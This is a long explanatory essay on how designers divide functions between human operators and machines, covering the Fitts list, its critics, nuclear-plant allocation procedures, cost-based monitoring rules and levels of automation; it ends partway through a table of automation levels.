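### An amplifier is easy to replace

A cheap circuit can multiply an error by a fixed number without a reaction time or lapses of attention. Verdi and colleagues built such a circuit to check their measuring equipment. It obeyed the same form of equation as the operator, and they could switch it in to replace him in both directions of control.

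The Naval Research Laboratory was soon studying operators who no longer steered but only watched a vehicle under full automatic control (Runner and Sweeney, 1961, *Comparison of quickened and unquickened displays for monitoring of vehicle performance*). Soon afterward, the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan based a general objection to comparing people with machines on the fact that operators could be replaced.

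In 1954 engineers often had a practical reason to keep a person in the loop, because a gunner could pick out an aircraft in the sky and few devices could. Birmingham and Taylor's rule is a guide to building the machine once someone has decided that a person will steer it, but it gives no reason for that decision. The more closely an engineer follows the rule, the less the person contributes that a machine could not.

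### Flight directors and fly-by-wire

The best-known descendant of the quickened display is the flight director, which puts a steering symbol on the pilot's main attitude display. On an approach to land, a computer positions the symbol by combining the aircraft's deviation from the glideslope (the radio beam leading down to the runway) with its vertical speed and other quantities, and the pilot manoeuvres to keep it centred. As with any quickened display, a centred symbol means that the pilot is making the right correction to reach or hold the path, not that the aircraft is already on it. Cockpits normally show the actual deviation as well, which gives the pilot something like Neal's combined display.

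Designers first test a flight director's formula on mathematical models of the pilot, then with real pilots in a simulator. The autopilot in many aircraft can follow the same commands, so a pilot who is centring the symbol by hand can press a button and let the autopilot take over as the amplifier.

Quickening is also attractive for head-up displays, which project symbols onto a transparent screen in front of the pilot. Space there is scarce, and a quickened marker can replace the ordinary one without adding a second symbol. But the pilot can then no longer see the true position.

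Fly-by-wire controls, in which the stick sends signals to a computer instead of pulling on cables, can simplify the vehicle itself. Neal calls the technique control augmentation. The computer can treat a stick movement as a request for a certain rate of roll, measure how fast the aircraft is rolling, and move the control surfaces until the two match. A control that would otherwise set acceleration then sets speed, and the pilot again has to supply little more than a gain. Because the aircraft itself responds more simply, the display can still show its true state. If a sensor or computer fails, however, the pilot may have to fly the more difficult unaugmented aircraft, like the spacecraft pilot whose automatic damping is off, with little recent practice at anticipating what it will do.

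## The Fitts list and its critics

Three years before Birmingham and Taylor published their rule, ten psychologists tried to decide whether a system should have a human operator at all. The Air Navigation Development Board, which was planning new equipment for American air traffic control, had paid them to plan research on the people who would use it. They spent the summer of 1950 visiting control centres and questioning controllers, wrote a first draft in late August and revised it three times. Fitts edited the report, and the list named after him appears near the end of its third chapter.

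Engineers and psychologists have criticized the list ever since but have not replaced it. Fitts himself was calling it trivial by 1962. According to de Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, a 1997 review of practitioners' opinions found that some version of the list was still the most popular technique for allocating functions. Cummings (2014), in *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine?*, saw little progress on function allocation in more than sixty years.

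### Four roles for the controller

Henneman and colleagues began the chapter with four roles that people might have in future air traffic control. *Fully automatic control* would have no operators, so psychologists would have only production and maintenance left to study. In *automatic control with human monitoring*, machines would do the work while people watched and maintained them, and took over when they broke down. In *semi-automatic control*, machines would still do most of the work, but people would routinely perform some critical functions requiring reasoning, planning or judgement. Finally, people might keep *primary control*, much as controllers did in 1950, with the help of better displays, computers and communications.

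The group did not claim that all four were equally practical or desirable, and it had serious doubts about human monitoring. It cited experiments by the British psychologist Norman Mackworth as evidence that people with little to do for long periods become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep.

An alarm would not solve this. If the equipment fails while twenty aircraft are approaching an airport, a controller woken by a bell has to know where each aircraft is, which ones are descending and what the machine has just told them to do. Henneman and colleagues pointed out that nobody can decide sensibly in an emergency without understanding the traffic at that moment and for a short time beforehand. They also thought monitoring "one of the worst kinds of work situations" for keeping anyone alert, yet the monitor has to follow the traffic all day to be useful for a few minutes.

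They concluded that human tasks should be active and intrinsically interesting. Activity keeps people alert, informed and in practice.

They also proposed that, as a rule, machines should monitor people, reversing the usual arrangement. Their example was equipment that would prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways had long worked this way, with men keeping the traffic moving and mostly automatic machinery guarding against collisions.

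This was a strong position in 1951, and the group knew the evidence was incomplete. Men were already monitoring electrical substations, and in special cases they might be more dependable than machines. Morris Viteles, who chaired the committee that sponsored the report, warned in his foreword that readers might dispute the claim that men are poor monitors. The group suggested testing the claim with surveys of power plants and military lookout posts.

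### The eleven statements

Henneman and colleagues did not ask what people do better than machines until after all this. The table paraphrases their eleven answers and gives an example or reason for each from the same chapter.

| Better in 1951 | Ability | Example or reason |
|---|---|---|
| People | Detecting very faint light or sound | The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night |
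| People | Perceiving patterns of light or sound | You recognise your own car in any light, from any angle, with any amount of dust on it |
| People | Improvising and using flexible procedures | People try many solutions to a problem, while a machine tries only those its designer planned |
| People | Storing a great deal for a long time and recalling the relevant part when it matters | New experience becomes part of what a person already knows, ready for use years later |
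| People | Reasoning inductively | Scientists form new principles from masses of data |
| People | Exercising judgement | An experienced controller can handle an emergency unlike any he has seen |
| Machines | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely | Disoriented pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to start levelling an aircraft by its instruments |
| Machines | Repeating routine tasks | Machines make fewer errors and do not get bored |
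| Machines | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely | People have trouble clearing their minds for the next task |
| Machines | Reasoning deductively, including calculation | A machine can examine every deduction from a set of premises |
| Machines | Doing many different things at once | A person can attend to only one demanding problem at a time |

The list's count of eleven is somewhat accidental. The chapter discusses ten abilities under numbered headings, then summarises them as eleven. The summary at the front of the report has twelve, because it separates speed from power. It also replaces judgement with "memory", even though long-term storage is already on the list. Given these differences, the list probably shouldn't be treated as a precise instrument.

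Henneman and colleagues had not offered it as one. They wrote that people "appear to surpass present-day machines", and added that nobody could foresee what machines would do later. They described some of their statements as little better than informed opinion. For example, they had heard that automatic telephone exchanges broke down completely when overloaded, whereas human operators would have got at least some calls through. They thought this worth investigating but would not call it a general rule.

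They also left out several things they knew a designer would have to consider. In most control centres, new boards for tracking flights stood where the controller's assistant could not see what the controller was doing, so the assistant no longer learned the job by watching, and the government might have to open special schools. Controllers told the group that fifteen years was a long time to last in the work. Pilots who relied too much on an autopilot might lose some of their skill at flying by hand. These problems do not fit into a ranking of abilities, but any of them could make an allocation a bad one.

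### Comparable or complementary

By the early 1960s, specialists were complaining that a decade of work had produced no adequate method for allocating functions. In 1963 Jordan blamed the practice of comparing people with machines. He accepted the facts in every version of the list, as de Winter and Dodou point out, but thought designers were using them to answer the wrong question. If an engineer describes a person in the same terms as a machine, the engineer will eventually find a machine that does better on those terms, and the machine will replace the person. Jordan wanted designers to treat people and machines as complementary and ask what the two could do together.

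A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose an inspector catches 95 of every 100 faulty parts and a machine catches 98. A designer who asks only which is better will choose the machine, and 2 faults in 100 will get through. If both check every part, and their mistakes are independent, a fault gets through only when both miss it:

0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001

That is 1 fault in 1,000, so the worse inspector is worth having. But if the inspector misses every fault that the machine misses, the second check achieves nothing. The right allocation depends on how the two sets of mistakes overlap, which a list that ranks one ability at a time cannot show.

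De Winter and Dodou reply that theories of complementarity rarely tell a designer whether to automate a particular function, and that they are hard to test because almost any successful system can be called good teamwork afterwards. Their reply has some merit. Jordan's own summary was that people are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible. De Winter and Dodou count this among the shortest versions of the Fitts list they could find, and rightly, because one cannot say how two things complement each other without comparing them. Jordan's objection is decisive against simply giving each function to the better performer, but much weaker against comparing people and machines.

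### Cost, values and the date

Chapanis, who had put the rubber wheel on the landing-gear control in 1943, was one of the ten psychologists who produced the list, but by 1965 he was among its critics. De Winter and Dodou name him among writers who, between them, faulted the list for leaving out cost, social values, job satisfaction, fatigue and how fast technology changes.

Cost, public preference and technical progress can each reverse an allocation based on who does the job better. A machine that does a job slightly better at ten times the price may be a poor choice. A town may want a person to decide who gets a council house even if a program makes fewer mistakes. Machines also improve, so one that performs worse than a person this year may do better within a few years, perhaps before the designer's system enters service.

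The 1951 group had already recognized that cost matters. They supposed that for any fixed budget there was probably one best combination of people and machines, but said they would not discuss economics. They also allowed for changing technology by including the word "present-day" in the list. The omission of social values is more serious, because those values affect what counts as a good result.

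De Winter and Dodou make the more general reply that no scientific model should include every variable, because a model with enough variables can fit any case without explaining it. They are sceptical of the elaborate alternatives to the list. A 2008 model, for instance, used a driver's age, the speed and the curve of the road to calculate the time to leave between messages to the driver. It produced a precise estimate of the driver's workload, but de Winter and Dodou doubt that the numbers would hold outside a laboratory.

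That is a fair defence of simplicity in a theory, but it would not help a designer who had used the list to produce a control room where nobody wanted to work.

### The paradox of exact description

In 1962 Fitts admitted falling into "the trap of trying to make a list", and called the effort "trivial and somewhat misleading". De Winter and Dodou quote him on a more basic problem than missing variables. If psychologists understand how a person performs a function, they have a mathematical model of it, which engineers can presumably use to build a device that performs it as well or better. Fitts concluded that if no machine can match a person at something, psychologists simply have not yet explained how people do it.

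On that view, the human side of the list consists of unsolved problems in psychology, and every success in the laboratory should shorten it. In 1987 the psychologist James Reason used the same idea to criticize the list. He argued that a machine should do any task that someone can describe exactly, and that any other task needs the ill-defined flexibility of a human being, so comparing their abilities adds nothing.

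Manual control, where a simple circuit could stand in for the operator, fits this argument well.

De Winter and Dodou call the paradox fallacious because the 1951 report credited people with abilities that nobody could describe mechanically. This reply is weak, since Henneman and colleagues wrote of abilities that engineers had *not yet* built into machines and never claimed that doing so was impossible in principle.

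A better answer comes from machine learning, in which a program works out its own rule from examples. To build a machine that recognises faces, engineers need a large collection of labelled pictures and a way to score the answers, but they don't have to write down how to recognise a face. An exact description of a function is enough to automate it but isn't necessary, so Reason's second category no longer belongs to people by default. Fitts's inference fails for a similar reason. Engineers can now match a human ability without understanding how people do it, so psychologists may learn very little from a machine's success.

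### Automation changes the work

None of these objections challenges the assumption that a function stays the same when it passes from a person to a machine. Dekker and Woods (2002) rejected that assumption in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, whose title uses a nickname for the list, from "men are better at, machines are better at". They argued that dividing work by asking who does what cannot succeed, because automation changes what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. Automating a human weakness creates new strengths and weaknesses, which designers often don't anticipate.

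The altitude alerter changed pilots' work in a small way when they began listening for the chime instead of watching the altimeter. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of 'human factors'*, give a more elaborate example from a 1996 study of heart surgery. A hospital had introduced new equipment for monitoring patients on a heart-lung machine. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff had to set up the equipment before every operation. Technicians plugged in the cables, labelled each channel, zeroed the sensors, assigned the channels to a window with a fixed scale and brought up that window on the screen. The staff came to call this the "normal" screen, although they had to rebuild it every time. No list of abilities would have included this job, because it did not exist before the hospital introduced the equipment.

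The Boeing 737 MAX is a much graver example. Hollnagel and Dekker describe software that was meant to leave the pilot's job unchanged by smoothing out the differences between the new aircraft and its predecessors, so that pilots could move to it without further training. The pilots did not know the software was there. When it took over and pushed the nose down, they faced a situation nothing had prepared them for, and two aircraft crashed.

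Dekker and Woods proposed replacing the question of who does what with "How do we make them get along together?" In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) named two properties a machine needs to get along with people. *Observability* means that people can see what the machine is doing and what it will do next. The 737 MAX software seems to have lacked this entirely. *Directability* means that people can easily redirect the machine when they see a need.

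They do not settle the allocation. A machine can be observable and directable while doing a job that a person should have kept. The human-factors researcher Gavan Lintern, whom de Winter and Dodou cite, objected that anyone who wants to work with engineers must keep a concrete interest in who does what. Engineers need an answer before they can order parts. Dekker and Woods showed that the first answer is provisional because the functions themselves will change once the machine is in use, which is a good reason to revisit the allocation later.

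Some of the criticism has also been unfair to Fitts. Hollnagel and Dekker portray him as the founder of a discipline that treats people as defective machines, and quote him as regretting that "we have hardly attempted to improve the worker himself". The words come from an early nineteenth-century textbook on mechanics by a writer named Dupin, which Viteles quoted in the foreword to the 1951 report. Dupin went on to rank the worker first among all instruments because the worker observes and corrects himself. Viteles used the passage to illustrate an outlook that psychologists were abandoning. He wrote that the principle now gaining ground was that "machines should be made for men; not men forcibly adapted to machines."

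Hollnagel and Dekker's wider complaint has some basis in the report. Henneman and colleagues described a person doing hard mental work as "essentially a one-channel computer". But the foreword included a reviewer's warning against relying exclusively on a machine model of human behaviour, so people in the field had heard this objection before the list was published.

### A theory of what gets automated

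De Winter and Dodou defend the Fitts list by treating it as a scientific theory that explains which functions people have already handed to machines, rather than as a method for deciding which to hand over. They judge it by six criteria from cognitive science: its assumptions should be plausible, its explanation should agree with what is known, and the theory should be understandable, be simple, describe existing cases, and extend to new ones.

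Defenders of the Fitts list argue that people automate a function when a machine does it better than they do, and otherwise have no reason to. In aviation, robotics and driving, machines mostly collect the data and run the automatic controls, while operators diagnose problems, plan and decide. People tend to automate predictable, repetitive work first. The theory has some value because it covers so many systems in one sentence, while most of its rivals are much more complicated.

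It is less clear that this is still the Fitts list. Suppose a machine overtakes people at recognising faces and an airport installs it at passport control. The general rule has correctly predicted the airport's decision, but the statement that people are better at perceiving patterns no longer holds. De Winter and Dodou accept that some of the eleven statements may have lapsed, so they are really defending the rule. They also count cost as part of a machine's performance, although the eleven statements never mention it. If "better" includes "cheaper", it is hard to think of a commercial decision to automate that would count against the theory.

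Human monitoring of automation is hard to explain with a theory that assigns each function to the better performer. The 1951 group judged people to be poor monitors and wanted machines to do the job. But as automation spread, operators moved from controlling by hand to monitoring and directing machines, as de Winter and Dodou acknowledge. People got this work because it was what remained after engineers had automated the rest, and nobody had shown that they were good at it.

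De Winter and Dodou make a stronger case when they defend the whole report. Fitts and his colleagues worried about lost skills, operators who could not take over in time, and jobs that automation would alter, decades before computers made these standard research topics. Critics who cite the list as a naive beginning have often overlooked the rest of the report.

### The list against machines that learn

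The 1951 statements about people are of two kinds. Some concern things that no machine had yet done, and a machine that does one of them permanently refutes that statement. The others are comparisons, and whether people do better than machines depends on the task, the person and the machine.

Of the list's statements, the one about pattern perception is the most clearly out of date. Henneman and colleagues wrote that engineers had built nothing that could match a person's versatility in recognising a car in any light and from any angle. In 2011, de Winter and Dodou cited studies in which computers had outperformed people at recognising faces and reading lips under certain circumstances. Phones now routinely recognise their owners' faces in changing light, with or without glasses. People may still do better in particular conditions, but designers can no longer assume that they will.

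The statement that people are better at long-term storage no longer holds either, since a computer can keep more records than any person, and for longer. Selective recall, the other half of that statement, was harder for machines, but de Winter and Dodou could already point to a program that answered general-knowledge questions. The statement about faint light is also out of date, though not because of AI, since laboratory detectors can register single photons.

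The report was blunter about inductive reasoning, claiming that nobody had built a machine that could do it at all. That is no longer true, because a machine learning program that forms a rule from examples and applies it to new cases is reasoning inductively in the ordinary sense. But the report's own example was the idea behind Einstein's theory, which sets a much higher standard. Comparing people and machines at that level requires knowing who chose the problem, what the machine had to work with and how much people contributed, and a test score leaves out most of this.

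Improvisation is difficult to judge for another reason. The 1951 argument for preferring people was that a machine could attempt only the kinds of solution its designer had planned. That argument does not apply to an AI agent, which can arrive at a sequence of steps that nobody wrote down. Whether people still improvise better in a real emergency is hard to test with an ordinary benchmark, because the test needs a problem that nobody prepared for, and developers can prepare for a problem as soon as researchers publish it. Records of actual breakdowns would be better evidence. The 1951 group recommended much the same for their telephone exchanges, suggesting that researchers study what happened during floods, wartime conditions and partial power failures.

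By 2000, computers were already competing with people at using past cases to predict how a new one will turn out, according to research that de Winter and Dodou cite. But judgement may also mean deciding which outcome is worth having. People and machines have no common scale on which one could score higher at that, so this part of the Fitts list's statement about judgement has been neither confirmed nor refuted.

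Most of the list's claims about machines still hold. De Winter and Dodou estimate that computing speed has increased about a billionfold since 1951, and human speed has not increased comparably. The statement about routine work needs more care. Fitts and his colleagues were thinking of machines that do the same thing every time, whereas a language model can answer the same question differently each time. Jordan's contrast between flexible, inconsistent people and consistent, inflexible machines does not fit such a model, which is both flexible and inconsistent.

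As the list of functions that people perform better shrinks, a designer who still gives every function to the better performer will give people fewer of them. Unless someone deliberately keeps other work for people, they will be left watching the machine in case it fails, a role that Henneman and colleagues had singled out as bad.

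## Procedures for dividing functions in design

Many designers automate everything the technology allows, without comparing people with machines, and leave the rest to the operator. In 1982, the human-factors specialist Robert Bailey called this leftover allocation. More than thirty years later, Cummings wrote that the predominant view among engineers was still to automate as much as possible, and that many of them saw the operator as a disturbance that a good design would remove. Designers can instead compare people with machines and give each function to whichever performs it better, or to whichever costs less.

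Suppose a hypothetical waterworks has three functions to allocate: keeping the chlorine dose steady, logging the tank levels every hour, and working out why a pump has stopped. Under the leftover policy, a machine controls the dose and keeps the log because ordinary sensors and controllers can do both. The operator is left to diagnose the pump, and may not have looked at a tank level all week when it stops. Comparing human and machine performance would probably assign the dose and the log to the machine too, but the designer would also have to ask which is better at diagnosing pumps. If the designer compares costs, the log may go back to the operator, who is already on shift and can write down the levels at no extra cost, whereas the machine would need a sensor in every tank.

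The cost policy depends heavily on what the designer counts. Wages and sensors are easy to price, but an operator's familiarity with the plant, which the hourly log might help to maintain, is much harder. A designer following any of these policies also considers the functions one at a time, and may not look at the job they make up together.

### A procedure for nuclear plants

In the early 1980s the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, paid for a more careful procedure. The consultants who developed it had recently searched American defence projects for precedents, since regulations there required designers to allocate functions. Price and Pulliam report in *The Allocation of Functions in Man-Machine Systems* that they found no project that had done this systematically for a whole system, which they blamed on the lack of a recognised method.

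In *A Methodology for Allocating Nuclear Power Plant Control Functions*, Pulliam, Price and colleagues (1983) tried to supply a procedure for dividing functions between people and machines. Earlier methods had relied on standard data about human performance, but most of those data concerned visible movements. A control-room operator may think for several minutes and then touch one switch. Nobody had good figures for that kind of work, so the new procedure relied on expert judgement. Price published a general version for other kinds of system in 1985.

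A small team makes the judgements. It includes engineers and human-factors specialists. Its chair, normally an experienced engineering psychologist who belongs to neither group, makes the final decision and need not follow the majority. The team should be able to allocate a function provisionally in a few minutes, because it will test the result later and probably change it.

The team first states the functions. One of the report's examples is heating, cooling and ventilating a building beside the reactor with filtered air. The team also lists the conditions in which the function must work, including normal operation, a fire, a radiation leak and a broken fan. By this stage the engineers have proposed a way to ventilate the building, so the team knows roughly what needs controlling.

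Some allocations are mandatory. A function has to go to a machine if the surroundings would injure a person, if the work is too fast or complex for anyone to do, or if the law or a safety policy requires automation. It has to go to a person if the law or a labour agreement requires it, or if no workable automation exists. People also keep decisions about the plant's goals, such as whether to run it and how much power to produce. If a mandatory allocation is impossible, the team splits the function, redefines it or asks the engineers for a different design.

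For each remaining function, the team estimates how well a person and a machine would each perform it. The team then plots one estimate against the other on a chart with six regions.

| Estimated performance | What the team normally does |
|---|---|
| Only the machine is acceptable | Automates the function |
| Only the person is acceptable | Gives it to a person |
| Neither is acceptable | Redesigns it, or keeps it only as a last resort |
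| Both are acceptable, the machine clearly better | Automates it |
| Both are acceptable, the person clearly better | Gives it to a person |
| Both are acceptable, with little between them | Decides on other grounds |

The chart needs two axes because machines aren't necessarily good at the functions people do badly. Pulliam and colleagues point out that people and machines can both sort objects by size at low speed, while neither was well suited to weighing many competing values. In the early days of aviation, flying an aircraft would have belonged in the region where neither is acceptable.

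The axes have no numbers because the team had no way to measure either kind of performance on a common scale. The boundaries between the regions are therefore no more reliable than the team's opinions.

Often the best answer is to divide the function further into steps, such as sensing, interpreting, deciding and responding, and allocate each one. In the ventilation example, thermostats run the fans and the equipment displays temperatures and trends. The operator watches for anything abnormal and, if radiation leaks, resets the dampers (movable plates that direct the air) to contain it.

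### Cost, knowledge and a job worth having

When a person and a machine would perform a function about equally well, the team can decide between them based on cost, the crew's preferences, or the availability of a design that has already worked elsewhere. Later, the team checks the lifetime cost of the whole design, including training. Pulliam and colleagues were particularly wary of designs that assumed expensive training, because managers who need to save money tend to cut training and simulators before hardware. Operators may then not be taught skills that the plant depends on.

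Automation can also deprive the operator of information. Pulliam and colleagues give an example involving the pressurizer, a vessel that keeps a reactor's cooling water under pressure. If a small leak starts, an automatic controller can hold the water level steady by drawing on reserves, so the operator may notice nothing until an alarm sounds. The operator would then naturally send in more water from the reserves, which may already be empty.

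A better display might help, but Pulliam and colleagues, like the 1951 group, thought people were too poor at monitoring for that to be enough. In their view, the operator also needs to do something with the information. They called this cognitive support, meaning work that designers include to keep the operator's understanding of the plant up to date.

The team therefore looks for functions that either a person or a machine could do well, and gives some of them to the operator. The crew is already "present and paid for", so assigning them these functions may save money. The tasks should not be trivial or demeaning, and the operator must have time for them. If the operator would still know too little, the team moves some functions from the machine to the operator.

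Here the procedure departs most from simple comparison, because the operator may get a function that a machine would do slightly better. The hourly log at the waterworks is a fair example, provided the operator thinks about the numbers while writing them down.

### Testing the allocation

Until now the team has accepted plausible allocations so that work can continue. It now looks for reasons to reject them. It asks whether an operator could perform each function alone, and then whether the crew could perform all of them together in every condition on the list. It considers heat, stress, shift length and supervision, and checks the cost and whether the planned crew is large enough and properly trained. Finally, it asks whether the operators would know enough about the plant and find the job satisfying.

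If an allocation fails a test, the designers return the function, or sometimes the whole design, to an earlier step. The early tests consist only of argument because there is nothing to operate yet. Price and Pulliam recommend trying the allocation on a mock-up or prototype once the designers have one. They considered testing to be the main advance over earlier procedures, which had ended with an untested hypothesis.

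The team also checks what control people retain over the automated functions. The operator should normally be able to override the automatic controls and see what they are set to achieve. The automatic controls must also receive information about the operator's actions, or the two may drive the plant in opposite directions. Pulliam and colleagues allowed exceptions for safety devices that operators cannot fully control. In their view, authority over such a device belongs to the people who designed it. This helps trace the authority, but it doesn't help an operator who later has to answer for the outcome.

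They called the allocation problem "intractable" and did not claim to have solved it. Their evidence was also limited. The United States had in effect stopped building nuclear plants, so they adapted some of the tests for existing control rooms and tried them on the ventilation system of "Grand Tower No. 2", an imaginary plant assembled from real designs. The trial showed that a team could carry out the assessment, but it could not show that a plant designed with the full procedure would be safer or easier to run.

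The exercise showed that designers of nuclear plants had not normally recorded what functions they had in mind or why they had automated some of them, and that nobody can reliably work this out by looking at a finished control room.

### Putting a price on mistakes

For one common function, noticing that something has failed, Sheridan and the psychologist Raja Parasuraman offered a numerical rule in 2000. A monitor can make two kinds of mistake, missing a real failure or raising a false alarm. The rule is to choose whichever monitor has the better expected value, counting both how often each outcome occurs and how much it matters. If correct decisions cost nothing and earn nothing, the comparison reduces to

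expected cost = p × m × M + (1 − p) × f × F

where p is the probability of a failure, m is the probability of missing one, and M is the cost of a miss. The probability of a false alarm in a normal case is f, and F is its cost.

Here is an invented example. A failure occurs in 1 case in 1,000, and missing it costs 1,000 units. A person misses 20 per cent of failures and gives a false alarm in 0.1 per cent of normal cases. A machine misses only 5 per cent but gives a false alarm in 1 per cent. Their expected costs per case are

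person = 0.001 × 0.20 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0.001 × F = 0.20 + 0.000999F

machine = 0.001 × 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.999 × 0.01 × F = 0.05 + 0.00999F

The two are equal when

0.15 = 0.008991F, so F ≈ 16.7

The machine is the better choice when the penalty for a false alarm is below about 17 units, and the person is better above that. Glancing at a second dial may carry a penalty of 5 units, in which case the machine is better by 0.10 to about 0.20. Stopping a production line may carry a penalty of 50 units, and the person is then better by 0.25 to 0.55, despite missing four times as many failures.

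The calculation requires the designer to estimate the cost of each mistake, which a simple comparison of accuracy does not. But the result is very sensitive to p, the probability of failure. If p is 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000, the break-even cost of a false alarm drops from about 17 units to 1.7. Designers often know least about the probability of the rarest failures, which may be the ones they most want to catch.

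The example also assumes that people respond to every alarm. In 100,000 cases the machine would correctly report 95 failures and raise 999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in eleven would be real. An operator who learned this might start ignoring alarms, and the combined system would then miss more than 5 per cent of failures.

The designer could also use both monitors and act on an alarm from either one. If their mistakes are independent and the second monitor is free, this would cost less than using the machine alone whenever a false alarm costs less than about 40 units. Above about 19 units, using the person alone would cost even less. The machine alone is therefore never the best option, although it seemed best when the designer compared it only with the person.

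### The whole job, and who answers for it

Sheridan and Parasuraman's rule deals with one function at a time. In 2014 the engineers Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett set out five requirements for an allocation as a whole:

1. Each person or machine can perform every function it receives.
2. Each can perform all its functions together, under realistic conditions.
3. The people and machines can coordinate their work with a reasonable amount of effort.
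4. The allocation suits the way the work changes over time.
5. Designers choose the allocation deliberately, preferably before they build the technology.

An allocation can assign a person tasks that are each manageable alone but not together. A pilot can reprogram a flight computer, talk to an air traffic controller and find a chart, but a sudden change of route may require all three at once. Average workload is a poor guide to such moments, so a designer has to examine when tasks occur, which may require a simulation.

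Coordination is also work, but the original list of functions doesn't include it. Feigh and Pritchett give the example of a pilot who controls the aircraft's nose by hand while an automatic throttle controls its speed. Changes in speed also affect the nose, so the pilot has to correct for what the throttle does. A designer who allocated the two functions separately might easily miss this.

Their most important point is that designers usually ask only whether a machine can carry out a function, and often only under expected conditions. When allocating work to another person, designers also ask who will answer for the result. A person normally remains responsible for what a machine does, which can produce the split between authority and responsibility that Billings criticised and that the researcher David Woods called a double bind in 1985.

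When a machine performs a function that a person is still responsible for, the person has to monitor it. Suppose a pilot is responsible for ten automated functions, and checking each one takes five seconds every minute. The checks take 50 seconds of every minute, although the designer's list shows ten functions that the pilot no longer has to perform. If the pilot cannot make all these checks, the allocation has failed, even if every machine normally works well.

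A designer can find mismatches between control and responsibility early by listing who or what carries out each function and who is responsible for it. Where the two differ, the responsible person needs the time, information and means to intervene. Otherwise that person can only trust the machine, and may well be blamed for trusting it too much.

### Skill, rules, knowledge and uncertainty

Cummings offered engineers a simpler way to decide where automation is likely to work. She started with the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen's distinction among practised skills, rule-following, and reasoning from knowledge. She added a fourth category, expertise, which people acquire by using their knowledge in many different and uncertain situations.

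| Behaviour | Example in flying | Cummings's advice in 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Holding heading, height and speed | Best candidate for automation, with reliable sensors |
| Rule | Following the procedure for an engine warning | Possible candidate, with well-tested rules |
| Knowledge | Choosing where to land after losing both engines | Automation can organise and filter the information |
| Expertise | Judging an unfamiliar emergency after handling many others | A person should reason, with automation helping |

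Uncertainty matters as much as the kind of behaviour when designers divide functions between people and machines. Driverless mining trucks repeated their routes so exactly that they wore ruts in the road, and engineers had to program in some variation. A route planner may send a driver into a road that an accident has just blocked. Both tasks depend on rules or skill, but only the route planner goes wrong because it lacks information.

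A function can become much harder when a sensor fails. Holding an aircraft steady is well suited to an autopilot while the airspeed readings are correct. On Air France flight 447 in 2009, ice disrupted the sensors that supplied those readings, and the pilots could not cope with the uncertainty. A designer who classified the function only by what happens on a normal flight would have missed this case.

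Cummings also warned against treating her scheme as a strict division. When an Airbus lost both engines over New York in 2009, the captain chose to land on the Hudson River, while the aircraft's computers helped hold the right glide. In a study by Cummings and colleagues of several robots searching an area, a person coaching the automation improved results by up to 50 per cent over the automation alone.

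Her advice on sensors and uncertainty has held up better than her view of what computers can do. In 2014 she wrote that knowledge-based reasoning and expertise were beyond computers "for now", partly because machines were still poor at recognising images. *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us* (2025), a review by NRC staff, acknowledges that AI can now rival or exceed people at some tasks once thought uniquely human. Nearly all the papers it covers that discuss keeping people involved still reserve decisions for people. That agreement is evidence of what researchers recommend, but much weaker evidence of what machines can do, because the review went back as far as 1983.

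### Theory, method and regulation

De Winter and Dodou quote Robert Fuld's 2000 description of function allocation as "a useful theory but not a practical method". They largely concede his point by defending the Fitts list as a theory and not a design method.

Price and Pulliam's search of defence projects supports him, as it found no systematic allocation despite a regulation meant to produce it. The procedure they helped to write may have made the job more orderly, but its central steps still depended on expert judgement. The NRC review suggests that this has changed little. Of its 123 sources, more than 39 per cent described purely qualitative approaches and nearly 25 per cent quantitative ones, and the quantitative approaches were not significantly newer.

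Still, a procedure can be useful even if it doesn't determine the allocation. The nuclear team has to name the functions, consider emergencies and write down its reasons, so that others can find and challenge bad assumptions. Fuld's criticism applies most strongly to the expectation that two competent teams following the same steps will reach the same allocation.

Nuclear regulators ask for roughly this kind of record. The NRC's current review guidance, NUREG-0711, divides human-factors work into four phases. The first phase includes function analysis and allocation, a review of operating experience, and an analysis of the operators' tasks (Idaho National Laboratory, 2024). Reviewers expect an applicant to use a structured process, repeat it as the design develops, and give technical reasons for the result. The guidance does not prescribe how much of the work people should do.

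The third revision of NUREG-0711 dates from 2012, but its main technical basis for allocating functions is a 1983 literature review, the companion to Pulliam and colleagues' report. A second Idaho National Laboratory report (2024) lists the procedure by Pulliam and colleagues among existing industry guidance.

International guidance is similar. The standard IEC 61839 sets out procedures for analysing and assigning functions in the design of nuclear control rooms, and rules for developing the criteria for assigning them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has also published guidance on identifying, making and documenting these decisions, which utilities can apply to both existing and new plants.

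Newer reactors complicate the choice because some functions may need neither an operator nor an automatic controller. A draft rule that the NRC introduced in October 2024 would require applicants to show how they allocate safety functions among people, active equipment, passive safety features and the reactor's physical properties.

The NRC review illustrates this with a burst tube in a steam generator, where heat from the reactor's cooling water turns a separate supply of water into steam. An automatic system normally shuts down the reactor, and the operator does so if that system fails. The operator then follows a procedure to isolate the damaged generator, though automation could do some of those steps. Meanwhile, natural circulation carries cooling water past the fuel without anyone having to control it. Even that function depends on people, because a maintenance worker who leaves the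 wrong valve closed can stop the water from circulating.

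## Levels and stages of automation

Most procedures for dividing functions end by assigning each one, or each step of it, to a person or a machine, but some jobs are harder to divide. In the 1970s, Sheridan's laboratory at MIT was working on mechanical arms for undersea vehicles, and an operator there could program one to take a nut off a bolt. The operator placed the gripper on the nut, recorded the position and set a limit on the force. The arm then gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded the limit, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back and turned it again. The operator could stop the arm at any time, or take over by pulling on a control stick.

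When a person chooses a nut for a machine to remove and judges how much force to allow, and a computer works out when to stop turning, it is hard to say which of them removes the nut. In their 1978 report on such machines, Sheridan and Verplank treated the division of work between person and computer as a matter of degree and set out ten levels of automation.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
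| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
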